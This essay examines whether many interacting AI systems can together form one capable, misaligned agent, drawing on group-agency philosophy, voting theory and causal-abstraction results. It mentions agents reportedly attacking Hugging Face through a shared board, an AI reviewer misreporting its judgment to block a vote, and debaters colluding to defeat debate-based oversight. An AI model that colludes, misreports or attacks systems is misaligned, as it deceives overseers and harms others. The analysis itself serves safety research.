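# Group agency and populations of AI systems: can many interacting systems form one capable, misaligned agent?

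## Groups, agents and populations of AI systems

Group agency is the capacity of a group to act as an agent in its own right, with goals and beliefs that need not match those of its members. Philosophers developed the idea for companies, courts and states. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, have since taken it up because developers have begun to run AI systems in large numbers and let them exchange messages, divide up work and trade. If many such systems together do great harm that none of them aimed at, it is unclear whether the group itself was a capable, misaligned agent or whether there were only many ordinary systems whose combined actions had a terrible result.

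The answer matters for threat models, the field's term for accounts of how a catastrophe could come about. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes the classic account, in which AI development leads to self-improving agents that gain enormous power relative to the rest of the world. This account requires at least one very capable system with bad goals. Drexler expected many AI services instead, each with a bounded task, and thought perverse interactions among them would be a routine nuisance that researchers learn to handle. Such interactions could cause trouble even if no single service were very capable or had bad goals. But if a population of systems can itself be an agent, the population might fit the classic account even though every system in it looks harmless.

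Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. A developer who tests each system and finds nothing wrong has still not tested the group. An engineer who wants to stop a harmful population would also want to know whether it resembles an agent or a power cut that spreads from line to line. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a 2025 position paper, measures agency partly by whether a system adapts its behaviour toward its goal when its actions stop having their usual results. If its route is blocked, an agent looks for another one, which a power cut does not do, however much damage it causes.

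### Agents, capabilities and misalignment

From here on, an agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and uses those representations to pursue its goals. This is close to the philosopher Christian List's definition. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that, for List, an agent has some states that depict the world as it is and others that depict the world as the agent would want it to be, and can act on its surroundings in light of both. The definition does not mention consciousness or a body, and List thinks that biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all realise agency.

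Agency on this reading may well come in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it into seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all of this without outside control. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny some agency to the larva, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand carried by a current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva. A note adds that an organised group may both consist of agents and be capable of agency itself. Whether a population of AI systems is an agent may therefore be a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question.

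Some philosophers have a much stricter standard for agency. Enactivists, who ground agency in how living things maintain themselves, hold that an agent must draw its own boundary and have norms that come from its own conditions of existence. Fourie notes that two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current large language models (LLMs, the text-trained systems on which most AI agents run) are not agents. By that standard, the individual members already fail to qualify as agents, before we consider the group.

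A capability is what a system can reliably bring about when it tries, under stated conditions, including its tools, time and permissions. The phrase "when it tries" is hard to apply to groups, because an observer can measure what a population brings about without settling whether the population itself, rather than its members, was trying to do anything.

Misalignment is the pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers, users or people at large intend. Strictly, only an agent can be misaligned, since only an agent pursues goals. People also use the word loosely for outcomes, such as a price spiral that nobody wanted. The loose use is harmless as long as nobody infers from a misaligned outcome that some agent wanted it.

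A related question is whether alignment composes, meaning that a group is aligned whenever every member is. Not all properties compose. A wall of red bricks is red, but it can be heavy even if each brick is light. Hammond and colleagues give one reason to doubt that alignment composes: agents that each serve a different person faithfully can still come into conflict, because those people have diverging interests.

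A model is one set of trained weights, and an instance is one running copy of it, with its own context and task. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two instances of Claude, Anthropic's model. One is prompted to book a flight to Istanbul, and the other is told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. The paper leaves open whether they would cooperate or compete. Both might be content as long as some flight gets booked, or each might fight for its own itinerary. A thousand copies of one model therefore do not automatically form one agent or share a goal. A population is any set of interacting AI systems, organised or not, and an ecosystem is a large, open population.

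### Collections, joint action and group agents

People waiting at a bus stop are a mere collection. They all want the bus, but this shared property implies nothing about what they do together. Two friends on a walk have a shared intention, meaning attitudes by which several agents act together on one aim. Each keeps pace with the other, and if one turned off without a word, the other would have grounds to complain. Still, it would be odd to say that the two friends form a third agent. A company seems to be something more, since it can buy another company and can remain the same company after every founder and employee has left.

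Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* gives the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's names for these types: aggregative, plural and corporate groups. A corporate group has an organisation and a decision procedure, and it keeps its identity when its members change. Real groups do not always fit neatly into one type. Eleven footballers carrying out a move they have practised for months are acting together, while the club that employs them is a corporate group. A group's size matters little. According to Shussett, what matters is how the group is structured and how its members interact, and in some large groups the members do not even know of one another.

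Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) describe harder cases in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They contrast a synchronised team with a random assortment of individuals, then observe that a group that seems to act as one may have no leader, like an improvising jazz ensemble or a school of fish avoiding a predator. It may even have no common objective, like pollinating insects and flowering plants, or a market of buyers and sellers.

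### A team, a swarm and a market

Three kinds of AI population serve as test cases for everything that follows.

In a team, one operator gives several agents roles and a common task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-agent tournaments between competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs among the things that AI can already do at high cost. Hammond and colleagues describe a more worrying team, in which one narrow system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises chemicals. If these systems were joined into a single workflow that tests and iterates, they might design dangerous compounds far beyond the scope of any one of them.

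In a swarm, agents with separate tasks begin to cooperate without anyone asking them to. For example, a company might assign fifty coding agents to fix fifty unrelated bugs in its software. The agents find a file they can all edit and start leaving notes there, and eventually some of them only check what others have written. Research has found parts of this pattern. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Riedl in which agents prompted to reason about what other agents might do settled into stable, differentiated roles that no principal (the person or firm an agent acts for) had assigned. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 may be an example from outside the research literature.

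A swarm differs from a team because nobody gave it a joint task. Having a leader is not what separates the two, since an operator can build a team with no planner. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts systems of LLM agents into centralised ones, where a core agent plans for the rest, decentralised ones, where agents interact as equals and group behaviour arises from their exchanges, and hybrids.

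In a market, agents with different owners and goals affect one another through trade, messages and shared resources. Hammond and colleagues note, for example, that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets. Agents in a market have no common task, and one agent's gain is often another's loss. In the experiments of *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that each behaved rationally in an environment with scarce resources settled into patterns that harmed the system as a whole, much as people do in markets and organisations. Of the three cases, the market is the hardest in which to find a group agent, and probably the closest to how AI systems from rival firms will interact.

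### Where the question comes from

Philosophers came to group agency by two routes. One began after the Second World War, when several commentators argued that the German people as a group were responsible for the war's atrocities. Lewis replied that only individuals act and bear responsibility for their actions. Held later proposed a middle position, that a collective with a decision procedure can bear moral responsibility but a random collection of individuals cannot.

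In Fourie's summary, Peter French held that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for reaching decisions, which turns the intentions and acts of individual people into a decision of the corporation. Carol Rovane, in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) and later work, argued that a group can be an individual agent in its own right, but that this causes some fragmentation in its members, because part of their point of view now belongs to the group. List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), asked under what conditions a group can form its own rational judgments from its members' judgments. Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents* (2015) takes a less strict view, in which different sorts of groups may form intentions and beliefs in different ways.

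The other route, called collective intentionality, starts from small cases, such as two people carrying a table upstairs. Its central puzzle, which Shussett takes from Schweikard and Schmid, is that two plausible claims conflict. A shared intention must be more than a sum of individual intentions, or it is not really shared, but it must also belong to the individuals who take part, since they are the ones with minds. John Searle answered that people have "we-intentions", which exist in individual minds but do not reduce to "I-intentions". Raimo Tuomela also wrote of we-intentions, and tied them to thinking as a member of the group. Margaret Gilbert appealed to a joint commitment that binds people into a plural subject, and Michael Bratman to individual plans that mesh.

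Nearly all of this work is about humans. Shussett calls extending it to other creatures a fringe view, though List and Pettit allow that a beehive might qualify as a group agent. Most of these theorists never applied their theories to software, and some conditions that people easily meet, such as each member knowing that the others are ready to act, need checking when the members are instances of a model.

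Drexler mainly argued that it is a mistake to assume a set of very capable AI systems must behave as a single agent. He wrote that there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents, and that an outsider can choose to deal with one agent or its competitor, which would make no sense if the set were really one entity. But he also gave an early warning in AI safety that coupled services might develop unintended, agent-like and possibly risky behaviour. Because he saw no bright line between agents and non-agents, he called for design research on keeping such systems stable and transparent, and for studies of what a system with emergent agency would be like.

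In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues list three ways in which multi-agent systems fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One factor is emergent agency, in which innocuous systems combine to produce qualitatively different goals or capabilities. They count a behaviour as emergent only if no part shows it when viewed individually, which excludes mere accumulation.

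The report treats emergent capabilities and emergent goals separately. A termite colony has the emergent capability to build a mound, which no single termite can do, but it may or may not have the goal of building one. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribe a goal only where doing so helps to predict behaviour. Their AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. The developers program each bot to raise engagement or to filter out unwanted posts, but together the bots might subtly and systematically shift users' political views, as if that were their goal.

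In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was thin. They knew of simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central control, but of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents and none that posed an obvious risk. Emergent agency is the only one of their ten topics without a case study. Interest has grown since. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists "emergent collective agency" as a separate risk category. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe large multi-agent collectives as one of four possible paths to superintelligence, which they informally define as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

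People hold broadly four views on whether many interacting AI systems can form one capable, misaligned agent. The first is that a group is an agent when its organisation gives it representations and goals of its own, as List and Pettit say of companies and courts. The second is that a group is an agent only to the extent that treating it as one predicts what it will do. The third, held by individualists, is that only single systems have goals and abilities, and that talk of a group's aims is shorthand for what its members do. The fourth is that a population can cause a catastrophe without being an agent at all, for instance by gradually taking over the roles through which people influence their economies and governments.

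## Organised groups as agents in their own right

List and Pettit introduce agency in *Group Agency* with the example of a robot, and many AI systems readily meet their definition. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that reinforcement learning (training by reward) already describes a system in terms of states, actions and an environment. The members of an AI population therefore usually count as agents, and the hard part is explaining how they could together form an additional one.

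List and Pettit argue that organisation is what makes a group an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that cooperation is not enough. Workers on strike, or villagers who provide a public good together, may share an intention and bring about a joint effect, but the agents are still the individuals. Members of a group agent also don't need to agree with each other. A firm whose members fight over its direction for years is still an agent as long as an observer has to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

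### The argument from social science

A sceptic will take "Microsoft intends to increase profits" as shorthand for what its managers, board members or shareholders intend. List replies that we have a provisional reason to believe that certain organised groups are agents. He argues that nobody can make sense of what these groups do without treating them as agents, and that if an explanation cannot do without some property, we have a provisional reason to believe that the property is real.

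The first premise rests on what social scientists do. Economists apply rational-actor models to firms, and scholars of international relations model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. Pettit (2023) also counts states as group agents. List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. The second premise comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because their best theories need them, and List thinks the same standard should apply to firms and states.

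The first premise is the weaker one. Modelling a firm as a single player may be convenient without being indispensable, and the philosopher Lars Moen doubts that such models help with prediction at all, because members act strategically towards one another. The premise is in one respect harder to defend for AI populations, because an operator may have a complete log of what every agent in a team wrote and did, while no historian can read every conversation in a foreign ministry. If the log is enough to explain everything the team did, it is less clear why anyone needs to treat the team as a further agent. A defender of List could answer that a log records only what happened, and that we can't know what the team would have done with different members or a different request unless we know what the team as a whole is set up to pursue.

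List is a realist about group agency. He thinks that successfully interpreting a group as an agent is good evidence that it has beliefs and goals, whereas Dennett thinks that being an agent consists in being successfully interpretable as one.

### Three reviewers and one decision

The other main support for the account is a result about voting. Suppose an operator has three AI reviewers decide whether a software change goes live. The change should go live if and only if it is safe and authorised. All three reviewers accept this rule, but they disagree about the facts.

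| | Safe? | Authorised? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | no (2 to 1) |

Each reviewer is consistent, but by majority vote the change meets both requirements and should still stay out. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. No agent can act sensibly on such judgments, and an operator who consults the three reviewers will get a yes or a no depending on which questions the operator asks.

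List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Take two propositions (here "safe" and "authorised"), their conjunction ("deploy") and the negations of all three. Each member has a complete set of judgments, which means that for every proposition the member accepts either it or its negation. Each set is also consistent and deductively closed, so the member accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. An aggregation rule takes these sets and returns one set for the group. List and Pettit ask it to meet three conditions:

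- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of such sets.
- Anonymity: if the members swap their judgments among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule meeting all three conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

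The reviewers' case contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions accepted by equal numbers of members get the same verdict from the group. Two reviewers accept "safe", two accept "authorised" and two accept "don't deploy", so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "not safe", "not authorised" and "deploy", which is also a contradiction. The proof extends to any larger odd number of members by adding pairs in which one member thinks the change meets both requirements and the other thinks it meets neither. Each pair raises all three counts by one, so they stay equal. If the number of members is even, half can accept "safe" and the other half "not safe", and the group then has to accept both or neither.

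So a group that wants to be consistent has to give up another condition. It could let one member decide, which breaks anonymity, or leave some questions open, which breaks completeness. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity instead. The reviewers vote only on whether the change is safe and whether it is authorised, and the group derives its verdict on deployment from the results. Both pass by 2 to 1, so the group deploys the change. Its judgements are consistent, but it has acted against the verdict of two of its three members.

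Suppose the change must also be reversible, and each reviewer thinks it fails a different one of the three requirements. For each requirement, two of the three reviewers still think the change meets it, so the group deploys a change that all three would have blocked. List allows for such extreme cases, in which a group holds an attitude that none of its members shares.

Philosophers say that a group's attitudes supervene on those of its members, meaning that once every member's judgments on everything are fixed, so are the group's. Hammond and colleagues also describe a collective's objectives as supervening on the objectives of the individuals in it. List and Pettit argue that this dependence need not hold issue by issue. Suppose that C changes its mind and now agrees with B that the change is safe but not authorised. A still votes to deploy, and B and C still vote against, but under the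 premise-based procedure the group now refuses to deploy because "authorised" has lost its majority. The members' votes on deployment are therefore not enough to predict the group's verdict.

How much this proves about AI teams depends on the procedure. A cautious operator might give every reviewer a veto, so that the group accepts "safe", "authorised" or "deploy" only if all three reviewers do, and otherwise accepts the negation. In this example the veto rule never produces a contradiction, and an auditor can read the group's verdict on each question from the votes on that question. The theorem doesn't rule out this procedure because the procedure treats "safe" and "not safe" differently, which violates systematicity. Later theorems rule out such procedures for richer sets of propositions, but not for a simple checklist. The members' attitudes on a question will therefore determine the group's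 attitude on it in some AI teams but not in others, and an auditor who examines only the members cannot tell which kind of team it is.

### Who answers for what the group does

In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry concluded that the ferry company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures, but in the legal aftermath no one was held responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List, who takes the example from Pettit, calls this a responsibility gap. Following Johannes Himmelreich, he says a gap occurs when an agent that nobody treats as responsible does something for which a human would have been responsible, and no one else is fully responsible for it. A hurricane leaves no such gap, because no agent causes it.

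On List's view, the members of a company are responsible for what it does only so far as they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. He sees no reason to expect that their shares will always add up to full responsibility for what the company did. He makes the same argument about the operators, owners and designers of an AI system, although they only build and run the system, whereas a company is made up of its members. In a population of AI systems, the member systems make up the group, so the theorem applies to them and the group. The people involved build and run those systems but are not members of the group. Responsibility could be lost between the people and the member systems, and again between the member systems and the group.

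List thinks it would be a mistake to blame the group itself merely because doing so would conveniently fill the gap. A group or an AI system is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses. He thinks well-organised corporations can meet these conditions. Many have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls being "conversable".

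List therefore concludes that regulators should permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. Assets or insurance may have to back the arrangement so that somebody can pay compensation. Where responsible AI is unrealistic, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if nobody can show that they were at fault.

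A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, rejects both halves of the condition. It calls the demand for moral AI too onerous, because nobody may be able to build such systems and a ban would forgo large benefits in the meantime. Human doctors often misdiagnose and injure patients, so a diagnostic system that does better could save lives without being a moral agent, and regulators could keep checking it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. The reply also objects to transferring liability. List's own argument assumes that the people involved are not fully responsible, so making them pay in full would burden people who don't deserve it. The harms could also be as large as those of a mistaken military strike, far beyond the food-safety cases in which strict liability is familiar. The reply proposes no-fault insurance for medical AI to compensate victims without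 blaming anyone.

The first objection is partly out of date. It relies on the claim that AI able to reason at all was still largely conceptual, and language models now write at length about whether an action is permissible. But List also requires a system to respond appropriately to its moral judgments, and a fluent answer is weak evidence of that. The objection about fairness seems stronger. But insurance, like List's strict liability, only helps after the harm is done, which may be good enough for a misdiagnosis but is not much use against a catastrophe.

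List's condition is harder to apply to populations of AI systems, which neither side discusses. A regulator could find every member of a team fit to be held responsible even though the team has no procedure for considering whether its joint decisions are right. If the members belong to different firms, it is also unclear whose legal representatives should take over the liability.

The problem would be most acute in a company without human staff. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI systems could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations. This is hard to deny on List and Pettit's account, in which a corporation remains the same agent when its employees change. If AI systems replaced the employees one at a time and the decision procedure stayed in place, there would be no obvious moment at which the corporation stopped being an agent. But nobody would be left who knowingly carries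 out its decisions. Of the people List would hold responsible, only those who authorised or designed the corporation would remain.

Genewein and colleagues also write that more computing power and the formation of group agents could push collectives far beyond human level, even if single systems get stuck near it because they have learned to think in human concepts. Group agency alone does not imply such capability, since many companies are agents and still decide badly. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question whether a collective of similar language models gains much from working together. They add that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, and that the gains often come from doing more work in parallel.

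### Telling group agents from pretenders

Not every organisation is a group agent. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three general views that dismiss group agents: that talk of a group's agency is a metaphor, that the agency really belongs to some distinct individual or set of individuals, and that a theory of the social world has no need of group agents. Any of these could still be true of a particular group, so they can serve as tests. His *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) adds a positive test. The group agents we recognise can enter into contracts and commitments with others, as people can, and they are more than fronts for individuals. To form such an agent, the members have to give it an identity and integrity of its own.

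Whether a team of AI systems is an agent in its own right depends on how its operator has set it up. If one system plans and the others carry out its instructions, the agent is probably the planner rather than the team, and studying the planner is the best way to predict what the team will do. If the operator approves every step, the agent is the operator. A team can still be an agent if its task comes from outside, since companies also get their purposes from their founders.

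The three reviewers do better under the premise-based procedure. None of them is in charge, and an explanation of why the change went live has to mention the procedure, because two of the three were against deploying. They still lack a way to make commitments. Suppose the operator adds a record of past decisions that bind later ones. The team could then promise another department to make no changes for a week, and keep the promise even if newer models replaced A, B and C on the second day. Such a team would be a small, simple group agent by List and Pettit's standard, but many actual teams would not meet that standard.

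The swarm of fifty coding agents starts out like List's villagers. The agents benefit from each other's notes, and some may share intentions, but the fifty have not reached a view on anything as a group. On this account, the swarm is not an agent at that stage. It could become one, and the nearest thing to an actual example is the message board of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to *The Hermon Moment* (2026), the agents' interactions produced a structure that the agents then treated as a source of constraints and reasons, so an agent's original task no longer fully explained what it did. One agent was a major coordinator but did not author the whole project, which suggests that the group was not simply carrying out one leader's plan.

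However, *The Hermon Moment* does not claim that the board meets all the criteria of corporate agency, and it notes that philosophical accounts generally require much more than coordination. That caution seems right. To count the board as a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, we would want to see it resolve a contradiction between two of its own conclusions, or hold its participants to an agreement it had made with an outsider.

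A market is clearly not a group agent, because it fails every test. "The market wants lower interest rates" is a figure of speech. The traders' goals, the rules of exchange and the prices explain what happens without a further agent. People can sign a contract with a trader or with the firm that runs the exchange, but not with the market itself. Markets also handle inconsistency differently from group agents. If the same asset has different prices in two places, the gap usually closes because a trader profits from closing it, without anyone having to make the market's "judgments" consistent. The firms that trade in the market, including automated ones, may well be group agents.

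### What could serve as a constitution

Human organisations have charters, bylaws and voting rules. The obvious counterpart in an AI population is the orchestration code, the ordinary program that passes outputs between agents, counts their votes and triggers the resulting action. List borrows the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for institutions and voting procedures among people. In an AI team these procedures are literally software, which probably follows its rules more strictly than most committees follow theirs. But to serve as a constitution, the program would have to do more than forward messages. It would have to turn the members' judgments into judgments of the group, keep those consistent as new ones arrive, and make the group's actions depend on them. This also requires a shared record, because without one the group could contradict an earlier decision without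 anything in the system detecting it.

Shared weights are a poor substitute for a procedure, even though a thousand copies of one model may well judge alike. If A, B and C always agreed, the dilemma would never arise, but the group's view would then be the view of each member, and there would be little reason to speak of an agent over and above the three. The copies may also stop agreeing once they have different prompts, and their shared weights contain no rule for settling a dispute.

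Pettit holds that individuals become a group agent when they undertake to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, objects that it is hard to see how a collection could do this unless it were already an agent. This is a puzzle for a swarm, which has no operator to write its rules. A team avoids it because its operator sets it up to reason as a group.

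A swarm could plausibly build up its rules piecemeal, without having to decide anything as a group. For example, one coding agent writes in the shared file that nobody should edit a certain module until two others have checked the edit. Other agents comply because it saves them trouble, and agents that arrive later treat the rule as standard practice. It is less clear whether a collection of such habits ever amounts to reasoning together, which Pettit's account requires.

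Even well-written rules depend on how the members behave. If reviewer B, who thinks the change is safe but not authorised, knows how the others will vote and wants to stop the deployment, it can misreport its judgment and say the change is unsafe. "Safe" then loses by 2 to 1, the change is not deployed, and the group has a false belief about safety on its record. Moen bases his objection on this kind of strategic behaviour. If it is common, the group's supposed beliefs reflect what its members want, which weakens the case for a group agent with beliefs of its own. Human committees have always had this problem, but an operator can at least test AI reviewers for it by running the same reviewer on the same change under different voting rules and checking whether its report on safety stays the same.

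## Agency as what best predicts a group's behaviour

On Dennett's view, a group is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as one. Its rules matter only through their effect on what the group does, so a group could be an agent without a charter or a vote.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its material make-up. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its position and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player may have dozens of legal moves, but perhaps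 only half a dozen are worth considering, so the intentional stance lets us rule out most moves even when we can't predict the exact one.

Dennett then claims that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs. This may include even a simple thermostat, though its "belief" is hardly about temperature, since it would work just as well if someone wired it to a water tank. If the thermostat could also see occupants shivering, use some knowledge of geography and choose between fuel suppliers, it would be hard to imagine it doing any other job. The intentional stance yields rich predictions only about systems with a complex internal structure.

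Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, extends the view to groups. If petrol prices go up, we can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles, because it wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people buy them when fuel is expensive. Some people would call Ford's belief a useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* grants that false theories sometimes explain things, but replies that explanatory power is still some evidence of truth. In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen argues that besides being predictable, an agent needs a "rational point of view", from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility. This requirement brings her closer to List and Pettit than Dennett's test alone would.

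Someone who follows only Ford's current executives may miss that their successors would have cut the same prices. This answers a sceptic who may object that predicting Ford is really predicting a few executives. Dennett discusses a more extreme version of the objection, about individual people. He imagines Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything humans do, particle by particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee every movement of his fingers. They have still missed a real pattern if they don't realise that a different phone call, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

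### Two models of the same group

Jørgensen and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical test. It is easy to find a goal that fits a group's past behaviour, so they also require the agent model to correctly predict the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system.

The test begins with a detailed model of the group's members. The model has a variable for each thing that can happen, such as an action, a message or a price, and each variable has a rule, called its mechanism, that sets its value. The mechanism for an agent's action is its policy, meaning what the agent would do on each input. The model also describes how the mechanisms respond to one another, for instance how one trader would change its policy if another changed its own.

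The modeller then builds a simpler model in which a single agent represents the group, and writes two translations between the models. One turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as fifty separate edits into one new version of the software. The other turns interventions on the members into interventions on the simple model.

We can now predict the effect of an intervention in two ways. We can make the change in the detailed model, let the members settle into a stable pattern and translate the outcome. Or we can translate the change first and see what the single agent does. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention that the translation covers. Leaving the system alone counts as an intervention, so the two models must also give matching probabilities for ordinary behaviour. A strong abstraction also requires that some intervention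 on the members can produce each setting of the simple model.

The group is a collective agent if the stand-in acts rationally in pursuit of some goal. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use "best response" as their standard of rationality, which requires the agent's policy to have the highest expected utility of any available to it, whatever the rest of the system is like.

### A pair that wants what neither part wants

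Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, have two parts. The actor chooses an action, the action affects the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Neither has reward as its goal, and the critic does equally well whether it correctly predicts a failure or a success.

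Suppose the environment has a good state, which brings a reward with probability 0.9, and a bad state, which brings one with probability 0.2. Action X leads to the good state 30% of the time and action Y 60% of the time. An accurate critic predicts a reward probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for X and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for Y, so the actor chooses Y. A single agent that wanted only reward would compare the same two numbers and also choose Y.

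Now we intervene so that Y leads to the good state only 10% of the time. The critic lowers its prediction for Y to 0.27 and the actor switches to X, as the reward-seeking agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all values of these probabilities, and that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. The actor and critic together are therefore an agent that maximises reward, although neither part does so itself.

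Their proof also solves a puzzle: the system as a whole clearly steers towards the good state, but a standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues had proposed viewing the pair as a single agent in 2023, but gave no argument for doing so. An auditor who checked each part separately for dangerous incentives would have found none.

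But the result depends on the critic being able to update its predictions. If an engineer freezes them at 0.41 and 0.62 before making Y worse, the actor will keep choosing Y. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the single-agent model has no critic and so the translation doesn't cover freezing one. Whether the pair counts as a reward maximiser depends partly on which interventions the modeller includes.

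Members with exactly the same goal can still fail to form a collective agent, depending on how they reason about each other. In another example from the same paper, two agents each choose between two options, such as an old and a new file format. Both get 2 if they both choose the new format, 1 if they both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose differently. If both are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick the new format, so the single-agent model gives the wrong prediction in that case. It would be correct if each agent chose on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice.

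### Parts that never adjust

Jørgensen and colleagues also want to be able to show that no collective agent has emerged. Their Proposition 16 concerns a simple model that is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and a decision-maker in it who stands for several members. It has two conditions:

- The translation loses no information about the decision-maker's inputs, so that two situations which differ for the members also differ for the stand-in.
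- Each of the members follows a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the mechanisms in the rest of the system.

If both hold, the stand-in is not a non-trivial agent. A non-trivial agent is one that changes its policy in response to at least some change elsewhere.

The proof starts with any two settings of the rest of the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting can be produced by some intervention on the detailed system. The members follow the same policies in both cases, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The translation keeps different inputs distinct, so the stand-in also responds to the same inputs in the same way, and its policy therefore doesn't depend on the setting.

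The first condition is necessary because a crude summary can make a fixed policy look flexible. For example, fifty bots might answer polite messages and ignore rude ones, while an analyst's only record of the input is the number of messages. If the same number of messages arrives but more of them are rude, the bots will answer fewer, and the group will seem to have changed its policy even though each bot still follows the same rule.

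How the proposition applies to language models is unclear, because it depends on what we count as part of an agent's policy. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so if we count everything in its context as input, its policy never changes. Any population of such models would then meet the second condition, but a single model wouldn't be a non-trivial agent either. If we instead count an agent's instructions and memory as part of its policy, the agents do adjust to one another and the proposition no longer applies. A developer therefore couldn't show much about a population's safety by using the first way of counting.

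Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help with debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find out the truth. Debate stops being reliable if the debaters collude and in effect become one agent with some other aim. Proposition 16 probably can't rule this out for debaters who learn from each other's tactics, because their policies aren't fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition only as a first example of this kind of theorem.

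### A thousand voters in five countries

A valid abstraction has to match exactly, which is a demanding standard for a real group. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore used a simulation to measure how close a group comes. The simulation has 1,000 citizens in five countries, with between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq − bq² − dQ²*, where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total pollution of all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens gain from some pollution at home, but the gain levels off and total pollution harms them.

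The interventions lower *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model then finds the pollution levels at which no citizen could do better by acting differently. The simple model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences. They tested the predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels that occur without any intervention.

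They ran the simulation with three ways of voting:

- In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make honesty the best policy. The country then chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
- In median voting, the country adopts the middle vote.
- In random dictator, one randomly drawn citizen decides for the whole country.

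| Voting mechanism | Change in error against the baseline | Error of the baseline | Error when countries are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| VCG | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |

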